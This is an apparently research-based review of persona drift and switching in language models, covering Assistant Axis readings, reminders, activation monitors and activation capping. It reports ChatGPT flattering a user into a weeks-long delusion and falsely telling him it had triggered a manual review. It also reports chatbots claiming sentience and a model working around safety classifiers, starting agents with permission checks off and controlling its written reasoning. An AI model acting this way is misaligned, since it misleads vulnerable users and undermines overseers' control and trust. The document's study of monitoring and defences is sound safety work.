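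Using borrowed transcripts could understate the gap as well as overstate it. The tested model's replies never became part of the session, so it could not build on its own earlier departures from character, as the two copies of Claude Opus 4 did in self-play. To measure this effect, researchers would have to let each model work through the same tasks itself, then question it using copies of its own transcript. The researchers say they have not yet done this for any of the 23 models.

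### A reminder and its placebos

The researchers also tried to reverse the change by inserting a single exchange of about 78 tokens, which they call A-anchor, between the session and the question. First, the user reminds the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user. Then the user asks for a bare command, and the assistant gives one.

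A-anchor raised nearly all the models' scores close to the maximum. To see how much of the increase came from the wording, the researchers tested other insertions on ten sessions with Sonnet 5. Three were placebos with the same four-message structure but no mention of the model's identity.

| Inserted text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: short headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
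| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| A-anchor | 2.91 |
| A-anchor's instructions given twice, without the example | 2.99 |

An exchange converting kilometres to metres produced about a third of A-anchor's improvement, so part of the effect comes from interrupting the session with any short, orderly exchange. On tests of strict formatting, the wording of the inserted exchange made no clear difference. Sonnet 5 passed 82% of these tests with nothing inserted, 90% with A-anchor and 89% with the unit conversions.

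The rest of the improvement on the questions is less impressive than it looks, because the reminder practically supplies the answers. A model given a reminder that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally repeat that when asked what code it finds most beautiful. A-anchor also raised Opus 4.1 to 2.77, although that model had scored only 0.88 after the filler. This moved it to a more cautious register than its default. A reminder that said only "You are an AI assistant" would be a fairer test.

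A-anchor shows that a few lines can have more effect than a long session. The effect also lasted, and Sonnet 5 still scored near the maximum after 100 more messages of ordinary coding. If coding text steadily pulled the model away from the cautious register, the score should have fallen again. So an explicit instruction can move these models out of the personal register and keep them out of it for some time.

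In a further experiment connecting this register to activations, the researchers steered Qwen 3 32B along the Assistant Axis until the projection recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 instead of rising. They tested only one layer and three steering strengths, but the result suggests that a model's willingness to state preferences is largely separate from its position on the axis, so a flat gap in the replies doesn't show that the projection was also flat.

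### Companions that lose their character

A companion app gives its model a persona, such as a devoted friend, and its users notice when that persona changes. The model could drop the character within a turn or two, which would be a switch, or the character's traits could fade over many turns, which would be drift.

In July 2026, Venkit, Wu and colleagues published ANCHOR (unrelated to A-anchor), an audit of companion personas. It used 2,008 synthetic conversations, 27 personas and three ways of giving the companion a memory. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ANCHOR found a "trajectory accuracy" of 44.4%, and that the companions' recall of the user's state was near chance with every type of memory. Distinguishing collapse from erosion would require scores for each turn of each conversation, which an overall percentage doesn't provide. Poor memory can also make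 a companion seem like a different person when its manner hasn't changed, for example if it forgets a user's bereavement.

Whether a persona seems to have faded can depend on how it is measured. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models playing students with ADHD rated their own symptoms much the same throughout long conversations, while observers' ratings declined. The stable self-ratings show the weakness of direct questions noted earlier. The observers' ratings fell only in unscripted conversations, so length can't be the whole cause, and what the model and its partner say to each other must also matter.

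Personas also eroded over longer conversations. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) followed models with assigned personas for more than 100 rounds and found that their replies became more like those of the same models without a persona. The personas faded on three measures (knowledge, style and staying in character), and faded more when the conversation had a practical goal. This fits the idea that ordinary tasks draw a model back to the Assistant. But these results are averages, which could hide sudden collapses in individual conversations.

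Records of real companion chats could help in studying erosion. Behnam and colleagues released 27,218 messages from ten people's conversations with an AI companion, over periods of up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of messages depended on anything outside the current thread. But this figure covers only the information a good reply needs, and earlier messages could still affect the companion's tone. The researchers rewrote every message to protect privacy, which may have removed the small changes in style that such a study would look for.

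### Chat logs from delusional spirals

Some long conversations have ended in serious harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

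Romantic messages and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation goes on, which would be a form of drift. But people who want a romantic conversation may also talk for longer, in which case the chatbot could have behaved the same way throughout. Comparing the early and late parts of the same conversations would help separate these explanations.

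The chatbots tended to match the user's latest messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Some of the increase is because romantic messages cluster in certain conversations, where a romantic reply was already more likely.

One participant carried a persona from chat to chat. At the participant's request, the chatbot wrote a ritual message describing its personality as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The participant pasted the message into new conversations and kept revising it. The persona could then be present from the first reply of a new chat, with no drift beforehand.

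### Allan Brooks's million words

The most closely studied single case is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in the Chinese edition of *Fortune*, reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness, that the conversation took about 300 hours, and that the delusion lasted about three weeks.

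With Brooks's permission, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. When Brooks realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT told him that it had triggered a manual review and that the conversation was marked as a serious incident. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. The safety tools' flags are separate from the ones ChatGPT described.

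The apparent switch in that exchange is misleading, because ChatGPT seems to have kept telling Brooks what he wanted to hear. It had encouraged his belief in his discoveries for weeks, and once he turned against them, it supported his complaint just as readily.

The same caution applies to Adler's statement that ChatGPT "built up delusions of grandeur" in Brooks over nearly a month, because a delusion can grow without the chatbot changing. If ChatGPT endorsed nine out of ten of Brooks's claims throughout, and the encouragement led him to make bolder ones, the transcript would escalate steadily even though the model's tendency to agree stayed the same. To tell this apart from drift using the repeated flags, we would need to know how their frequency changed from day to day and what Brooks had written just before each one.

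Brooks eventually stopped believing the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. This fits the view that the transcript sustained ChatGPT's behaviour, because Gemini had not taken part in that conversation. But Gemini is a different model, and Brooks may have asked it more sceptical questions. Asking ChatGPT the same questions in a new chat would have been a better comparison.

The case shows that a widely used assistant can reinforce a delusion for weeks, and that existing tools can detect many of the messages involved. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people studied the conversation only after it had gone badly wrong, and there is no set of equally long, harmless conversations to compare it with. A researcher could test for drift by adapting the method *ContextEcho* uses on coding sessions, copying the transcript up to the end of each day and adding the same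 sober question about Brooks's mathematics to each copy. If the model had drifted, its answers should become steadily less critical from one day to the next.

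## Whether a monitor would see the change in time

Flags on ChatGPT's messages could have helped Allan Brooks only if someone had acted on them before his delusion took hold. How much time a monitor would give someone to act depends on whether the model drifts gradually out of the Assistant persona or switches to another one.

Suppose a model's projection on the Assistant Axis starts at 10 and falls by 0.5 a turn, and its replies become harmful when the projection reaches 5. An alarm set at 8 goes off at turn 4 and the harm begins at turn 10, which leaves six turns to act. If the projection instead stays at 10 through turn 9 and drops to 5 at turn 10, the alarm goes off on the same turn as the first harmful reply.

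Real projections also vary from reply to reply. If that variation has a standard deviation of 1, a model that stays at 10 will fall below 8 by chance on 2.3% of turns, and 29% of harmless 15-turn conversations will set off the alarm at least once. Averaging the last three replies cuts false alarms to about 0.03% of turns. But the average lags a steady decline by one turn, so the alarm gives five turns of warning instead of six. Averaging is worse for a sudden drop from 10 to 5, because the first low reply only brings the average down to 8.3 and the alarm doesn't go off until the second harmful reply. A developer who expects drift should therefore average over several replies, while one who expects switches should react to single readings and accept more false alarms.

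### Departures that do no harm

Sometimes the model really has left the Assistant persona, but only because the user asked it to, as when a novelist requests a villain's monologue. In the small Gemma model that Danilov and colleagues studied, one of the role-play features was active in every story that users requested, so an alarm tied to it would go off for all of them. An alarm on the Assistant Axis would also go off for harmless roles, since playing an angel would trigger it as readily as playing a demon.

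Because harmful conversations are rare, even a good monitor will mostly produce false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, and that a monitor flags 93% of those and 5% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 93 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag only prompts a second model to check the conversation, but not if it ends the conversation.

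A monitor could try to ignore departures from character that the user requested by comparing the projection with the value predicted from the latest user message. The regression by Lu and colleagues suggests that such predictions are feasible, and a low projection would then be expected after a request to play a villain. But a distressed user's message also predicts a low projection, so the monitor would ignore some of the worst cases too. It would probably help more to also measure the harmful trait directly, for example with a persona vector for malice or sycophancy.

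### Reading the persona before the reply

Switches would be less of a problem if a monitor could detect the new persona before the model wrote anything. Anthropic found that persona vectors become active before the reply, which suggests that a monitor sometimes could. The researchers used system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and paired each with various questions. Anthropic suggests that developers could intervene when a vector becomes more active, or that users could see its activity themselves. A user who saw that the sycophancy vector was highly active might trust the model's praise less.

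A vector can predict behaviour well across very different prompts and still fail at the harder task of telling good replies from bad ones under the same prompt. For example, the vector's reading might average 10 under a prompt that encourages evil, where 90% of replies are evil, and 0 under a prompt that discourages it, where 10% are. If the readings under each prompt vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, the overall correlation between reading and behaviour is about 0.78, although the reading contains no information about which replies to a given prompt will be evil. The system prompt stays the same throughout most conversations, so a monitor depends on the correlation within one type of prompt.

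Random sampling also limits what a monitor can learn from the activations before the reply begins. If the model could still produce either of two characters, the activations might show the probability of each, but not which one the user will get. A monitor has to read the activations during the reply to find that out.

This is already practical for another kind of harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes ICP, a monitor that reads a model's activations in real time to detect harmful hacking requests and assistance. With a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, it detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks (short segments) in sessions held back for testing. It starts flagging when the model gives harmful help and stops when the model safely refuses, so it can detect harm without a gradual build-up. It slows the system only slightly.

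ICP's developers trained it on labels for individual chunks, which let it locate harm more accurately than training on a single label for each session. Its performance was still improving at one million labelled chunks, so a comparable monitor for personas might need far more labelled text than persona researchers have used so far. "Out of character" is also harder to label than "helps with a cyberattack".

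### Readings before a destructive action

Some evidence from a frontier model suggests that activations can give advance warning, although of reckless actions and not of a full change of persona. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that directions for positive emotions such as peacefulness became more active over the five actions before the model did something destructive, such as deleting something it shouldn't have. Directions for negative emotions and for "rigor" personas, such as a cautious or perfectionist character, became less active.

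The summary gives the size of these changes as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For positive emotions, d rose from 0.25 to 0.6. The emotions seem to have partly caused the destructive actions, since steering the model toward positive emotion increased those actions by about 4%, while steering it toward negative emotion or rigor reduced them by about 5–6%.

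A rise over five actions looks like drift, but a value of 0.6 gives a weak alarm. If the comparison is with ordinary actions, and both sets of readings follow bell curves of the same width, an alarm that goes off for 5% of ordinary actions would catch only about 15% of the destructive ones, even at the peak. The rise is also an average over many episodes, which may hide jumps in individual episodes. Combining several directions might work better, as it did when Nghiem and colleagues used seven traits to detect misalignment during fine-tuning.

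### A floor instead of an alarm

Activation capping needs no warning time, because it corrects the projection at every token without waiting for an alarm. Despite the name, Lu and colleagues use it to set a floor. In each layer they cap, they change the activation *h* as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of *h* onto it, and τ is the floor. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the difference is −2. The formula subtracts −2*v*, which is the same as adding 2*v*, so the projection rises to 5. If the projection is 7, the difference is 2, so the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change.

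In a two-dimensional example where the axis points along (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1.5) has a projection of 3. Capping adds (1.2, 1.6), which moves the activation to (4.2, 3.1) and raises the projection to 5. Because the activation moves only along the axis, anything the model represents at right angles to it, such as the topic or an unrelated trait, stays the same in that layer.

Lu and colleagues chose the floor from the projections of 912,000 responses, in which the models acted either as the Assistant or as other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving ability. They also found that a useful effect required capping several neighbouring layers at once. The best settings covered 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the middle to late part of the network.

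The floor chosen for capping is close to the *average* projection of the Assistant's own responses. If those projections are spread evenly around their average, about half are below the floor. The cap would then often adjust a model that was behaving normally, although Anthropic calls capping a "light-touch intervention" that acts only when activations leave their normal range. Most of these adjustments would be small.

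### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues report that capping, with the best settings, reduced harmful responses to 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts by nearly 60%. Anthropic's summary gives the figure as roughly 50%. The rates without capping were 65% to 89%, so a 60% cut would still leave harmful responses to between a quarter and about a third of the prompts.

The models' abilities hardly changed. Lu and colleagues used four tests:

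- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions (541 problems)
- MMLU Pro, which covers general knowledge (1,400 problems)
- GSM8k, which consists of school maths problems (1,000 problems)
- EQ-Bench, which tests emotional intelligence (171 problems)

They included the last of these because they suspected capping might weaken a model's social skills. Some settings improved scores slightly. However, none of the four tests covers fiction or sustained role-play, where a floor on Assistant-like activations seems most likely to do damage. Comparing stories written with and without the cap would test for this.

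The 60% figure may also be slightly too high, because Lu and colleagues compared many settings on these prompts and reported the result for the best one. With 1,100 prompts, luck probably accounts for only a few percentage points.

They also replayed their case studies by sending the same user messages to capped models. Qwen still accepted the role of information broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused the user's requests. In the conversation about AI consciousness, it hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. In the conversation with the traumatised user, it still offered support but encouraged the user to have contact with other people. Capped Llama recognised the user's suicidal thoughts as a sign of serious distress.

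These replays are encouraging, but they aren't an independent test, because Lu and colleagues also used the case studies to check their choice of settings. The user's messages were also fixed in advance, but a real user who got hedged answers might have calmed down, argued harder or left for another chatbot.

Capping can act on sudden departures as well as gradual ones. If the projection falls from 10 to 2 between one word and the next, the cap raises it to a set minimum at that same word, and it also keeps a slow decline from going below that minimum. A developer could therefore use a cap against departures that involve a large fall in the projection without first settling whether they are drifts or switches. A cap does little about a change that leaves the projection where it was, such as a switch between two characters equally close to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a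 single linear direction captures everything about the Assistant.

### Capping only after an alarm

Developers might prefer to turn the cap on only when an alarm goes off, so that it doesn't affect ordinary conversations. Two small experiments in *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) suggest that this could work less well than capping from the start. Both used Qwen 3 32B and conversations in which the model comes to describe itself as conscious.

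The first experiment capped the activations only while Qwen was writing its replies. Its projections stayed near the Assistant on those replies, but were nearly the same as without the cap on the user's words. Beckmann and Butlin think the model uses the axis to represent the user while it reads the user's messages. Whatever the explanation, a monitor that averaged over the whole transcript would partly be measuring the user.

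In the second experiment, the researchers had Qwen process a conversation in which it had already departed from the Assistant. They then shifted the activations it had stored for its own earlier replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis in 16 layers, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the edited model always called itself a language model. On 12 other questions, the edit lowered a judge model's score for departure from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale of 0 to 9.

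The text seems to influence the current persona partly through the activations stored for earlier replies. A cap that starts at turn 10 would leave the uncorrected activations from turns 1 to 9 in place, and the model would keep using them. A developer could recompute the earlier turns with the cap on, but this would take extra time. The result comes from one model and one type of conversation, and Beckmann and Butlin call it preliminary.

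### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Persona alarms and caps both assume that a direction has the same meaning at turn 15 as at turn 1. The main objection is that this isn't true of every direction. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that directions for factuality and ethics can reverse within a few turns.

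The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave the model each question with both possible answers filled in. They looked for a direction in the activations that separated true answers from false ones, and checked it on questions they had left out.

Their margin score measures how well the direction still separates true answers from false ones later in a conversation. For each question, they subtract the false answer's score along the direction from the true answer's, then add up the differences. If "No" (the true answer about sound) scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the question contributes 5. If a conversation changes those scores to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. A negative total means that false answers now score higher on average than true ones.

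Lampinen and colleagues caused this with a simple prompt that told the model it was opposite day and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin turned negative for both the factuality direction and a similar direction based on questions about ethics. The directions may only have tracked the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true or ethical one.

To rule that out for factuality, they built a new direction from examples with and without the opposite-day prompt. It had to pick out the true answer even when the model was supposed to give the false one. They then replayed two conversations, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model spoke about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. The new direction also reversed for questions about the subject of each conversation, but stayed roughly the same for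 general questions.

The model's own answers followed a similar pattern. The table shows how many it got right.

| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness talk | After chakra talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 45% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | – | 0% |

Other models had written the replayed conversations, but the direction also reversed when Gemma wrote its own replies in the conversation about consciousness. It changed much less after Gemma had written a science-fiction story at the user's request. This suggests that some readings could help a monitor avoid false alarms by distinguishing open fiction from a role that the model has slipped into.

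The effect of steering could also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that, when used for steering, made the model more likely to answer "Yes" if there was no earlier conversation. The same steering made "No" more likely after the chakra conversation, but still made "Yes" more likely after the conversation about consciousness. A developer who tests an intervention on short prompts can't assume that it will have the same effect late in a long chat.

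The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which covers a handful of conversations and two concepts. Lampinen and colleagues showed the reversal for ethics only on opposite day, without the stricter control. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the smallest version they tested, so it may be stronger in larger models.

Still, a factuality monitor could fail when someone like Brooks needs it. When a model assures a user that they have made a world-changing discovery, the factuality direction may mark the claim as true because the model is playing a character who believes it.

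### Could the Assistant Axis reverse too?

Lampinen and colleagues didn't test the Assistant Axis, but there is reason to expect it to be more stable. They think the reversals happen because the model is playing a role. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the factuality readings flipped with each change of speaker. If a change of role causes the reversals, a direction that measures the role itself should register the change and remain reliable. The projection onto the axis should fall when the model begins to speak as a god, even though the factuality reading has become unreliable.

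The capped case studies also support this. Raising the projection late in those conversations still made the replies more like the Assistant's, so the direction's effect hadn't reversed.

But Lu and colleagues built the axis from single answers with no earlier conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues' results give reason for caution about directions built that way. In *ContextEcho*, steering unexpectedly made Qwen more willing to state preferences, which might also mean that the axis works differently in a long coding session.

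A version of the margin score could test the axis directly. A researcher would take a saved conversation and add the same question after turns 1, 5 and 15, each time with two prepared answers, one in the Assistant's voice and one in a ghost's. If the Assistant's answer projects higher on the axis by about the same amount each time, the axis still measures the same thing. If the gap shrinks, an alarm level chosen at turn 1 will be wrong by turn 15. If the gap reverses, a cap would push the model towards the ghost.

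### Choosing when to step in

Even when a model drifts steadily, detecting the drift may not improve the outcome. Leins and colleagues tested this in September 2026 using their simulated students with ADHD. In some conversations, the system reminded the model of its persona after turns 8, 16 and 24. In others, it checked the student's symptom score, which runs from 0 to 54, every four turns from turn 8 to turn 24, and sent a reminder only if the score had moved at least 4.3 points from its value at turn 4.

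Reminders triggered by drift worked no better overall than scheduled ones. The symptom score fell more slowly with triggered reminders, but only by 0.11 points per four turns, with an uncertainty range from 0.29 points slower to 0.08 points faster. Without any reminders, it fell by about 2.4 points per four turns. The system typically sent four or five triggered reminders per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

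One reason is that an alarm of this kind can only react to drift that has already happened. Another is that drift was so common in these conversations that scheduled reminders were usually needed. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, several times the drop needed to set off the alarm. The result doesn't rule out alarms for rare departures. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 departed from the Assistant, scheduled reminders would be unnecessary in the other 999, and an alarm could be much more efficient.

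The reminders also wore off quickly. When the system repeated the full persona on the fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over the next four turns, but it fell by 5.2 points over periods without a reminder, a figure that includes the early decline before the first reminder. The system removed each of these reminders after one reply, while A-anchor, the reminder used in the coding sessions, stayed in the transcript and still had an effect 100 messages later. Leaving a correction in the transcript may matter more than timing it well.

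Monitoring was more useful for deciding what to correct. A monitor model compared the student's current score for each symptom with the score at turn 4. Its instructions, which named the symptoms that had faded or become exaggerated, reduced the rate of drift by 87%. However, the same 18 symptoms determined both the instructions and the final score, so the model receiving them may partly have learned what the judges scored. Leins and colleagues also did not test these instructions on a fixed schedule. If the finding carries over to the Assistant, a monitor that reports growing flattery would be more useful than one that reports only a falling projection.

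### What developers monitor

Anthropic already analyzes its models' activations on some deployment data. According to *Section 5* of the outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, its researchers built directions for emotions from the model's activations on synthetic stories, then used them to measure the model's internal emotional state in deployment and other settings. The same kind of pipeline could record projections on the Assistant Axis.

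*Section 4b* reports that, during training, an automated system sampled transcripts and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active. This helps developers study a model, but a system that warns users would have to act during the conversation.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or started other agents with permission checks turned off. These made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions covered. A model could take such actions without leaving the Assistant persona. The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which Anthropic considers weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Activation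 readings would become more useful if written reasoning became less reliable.

Businesses that use a closed model through an interface can't read its activations. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) offers a substitute that needs only text. It checks each prompt against a set of reference texts, called anchors, and reports which one matched. Users can write their own anchors for the kinds of drift that concern them. Since the latest user message predicts much of a model's position on the Assistant Axis, checking prompts could give early warning in conversations that escalate through the user's messages. But it will miss a persona switch that happens while the model is answering an ordinary question.
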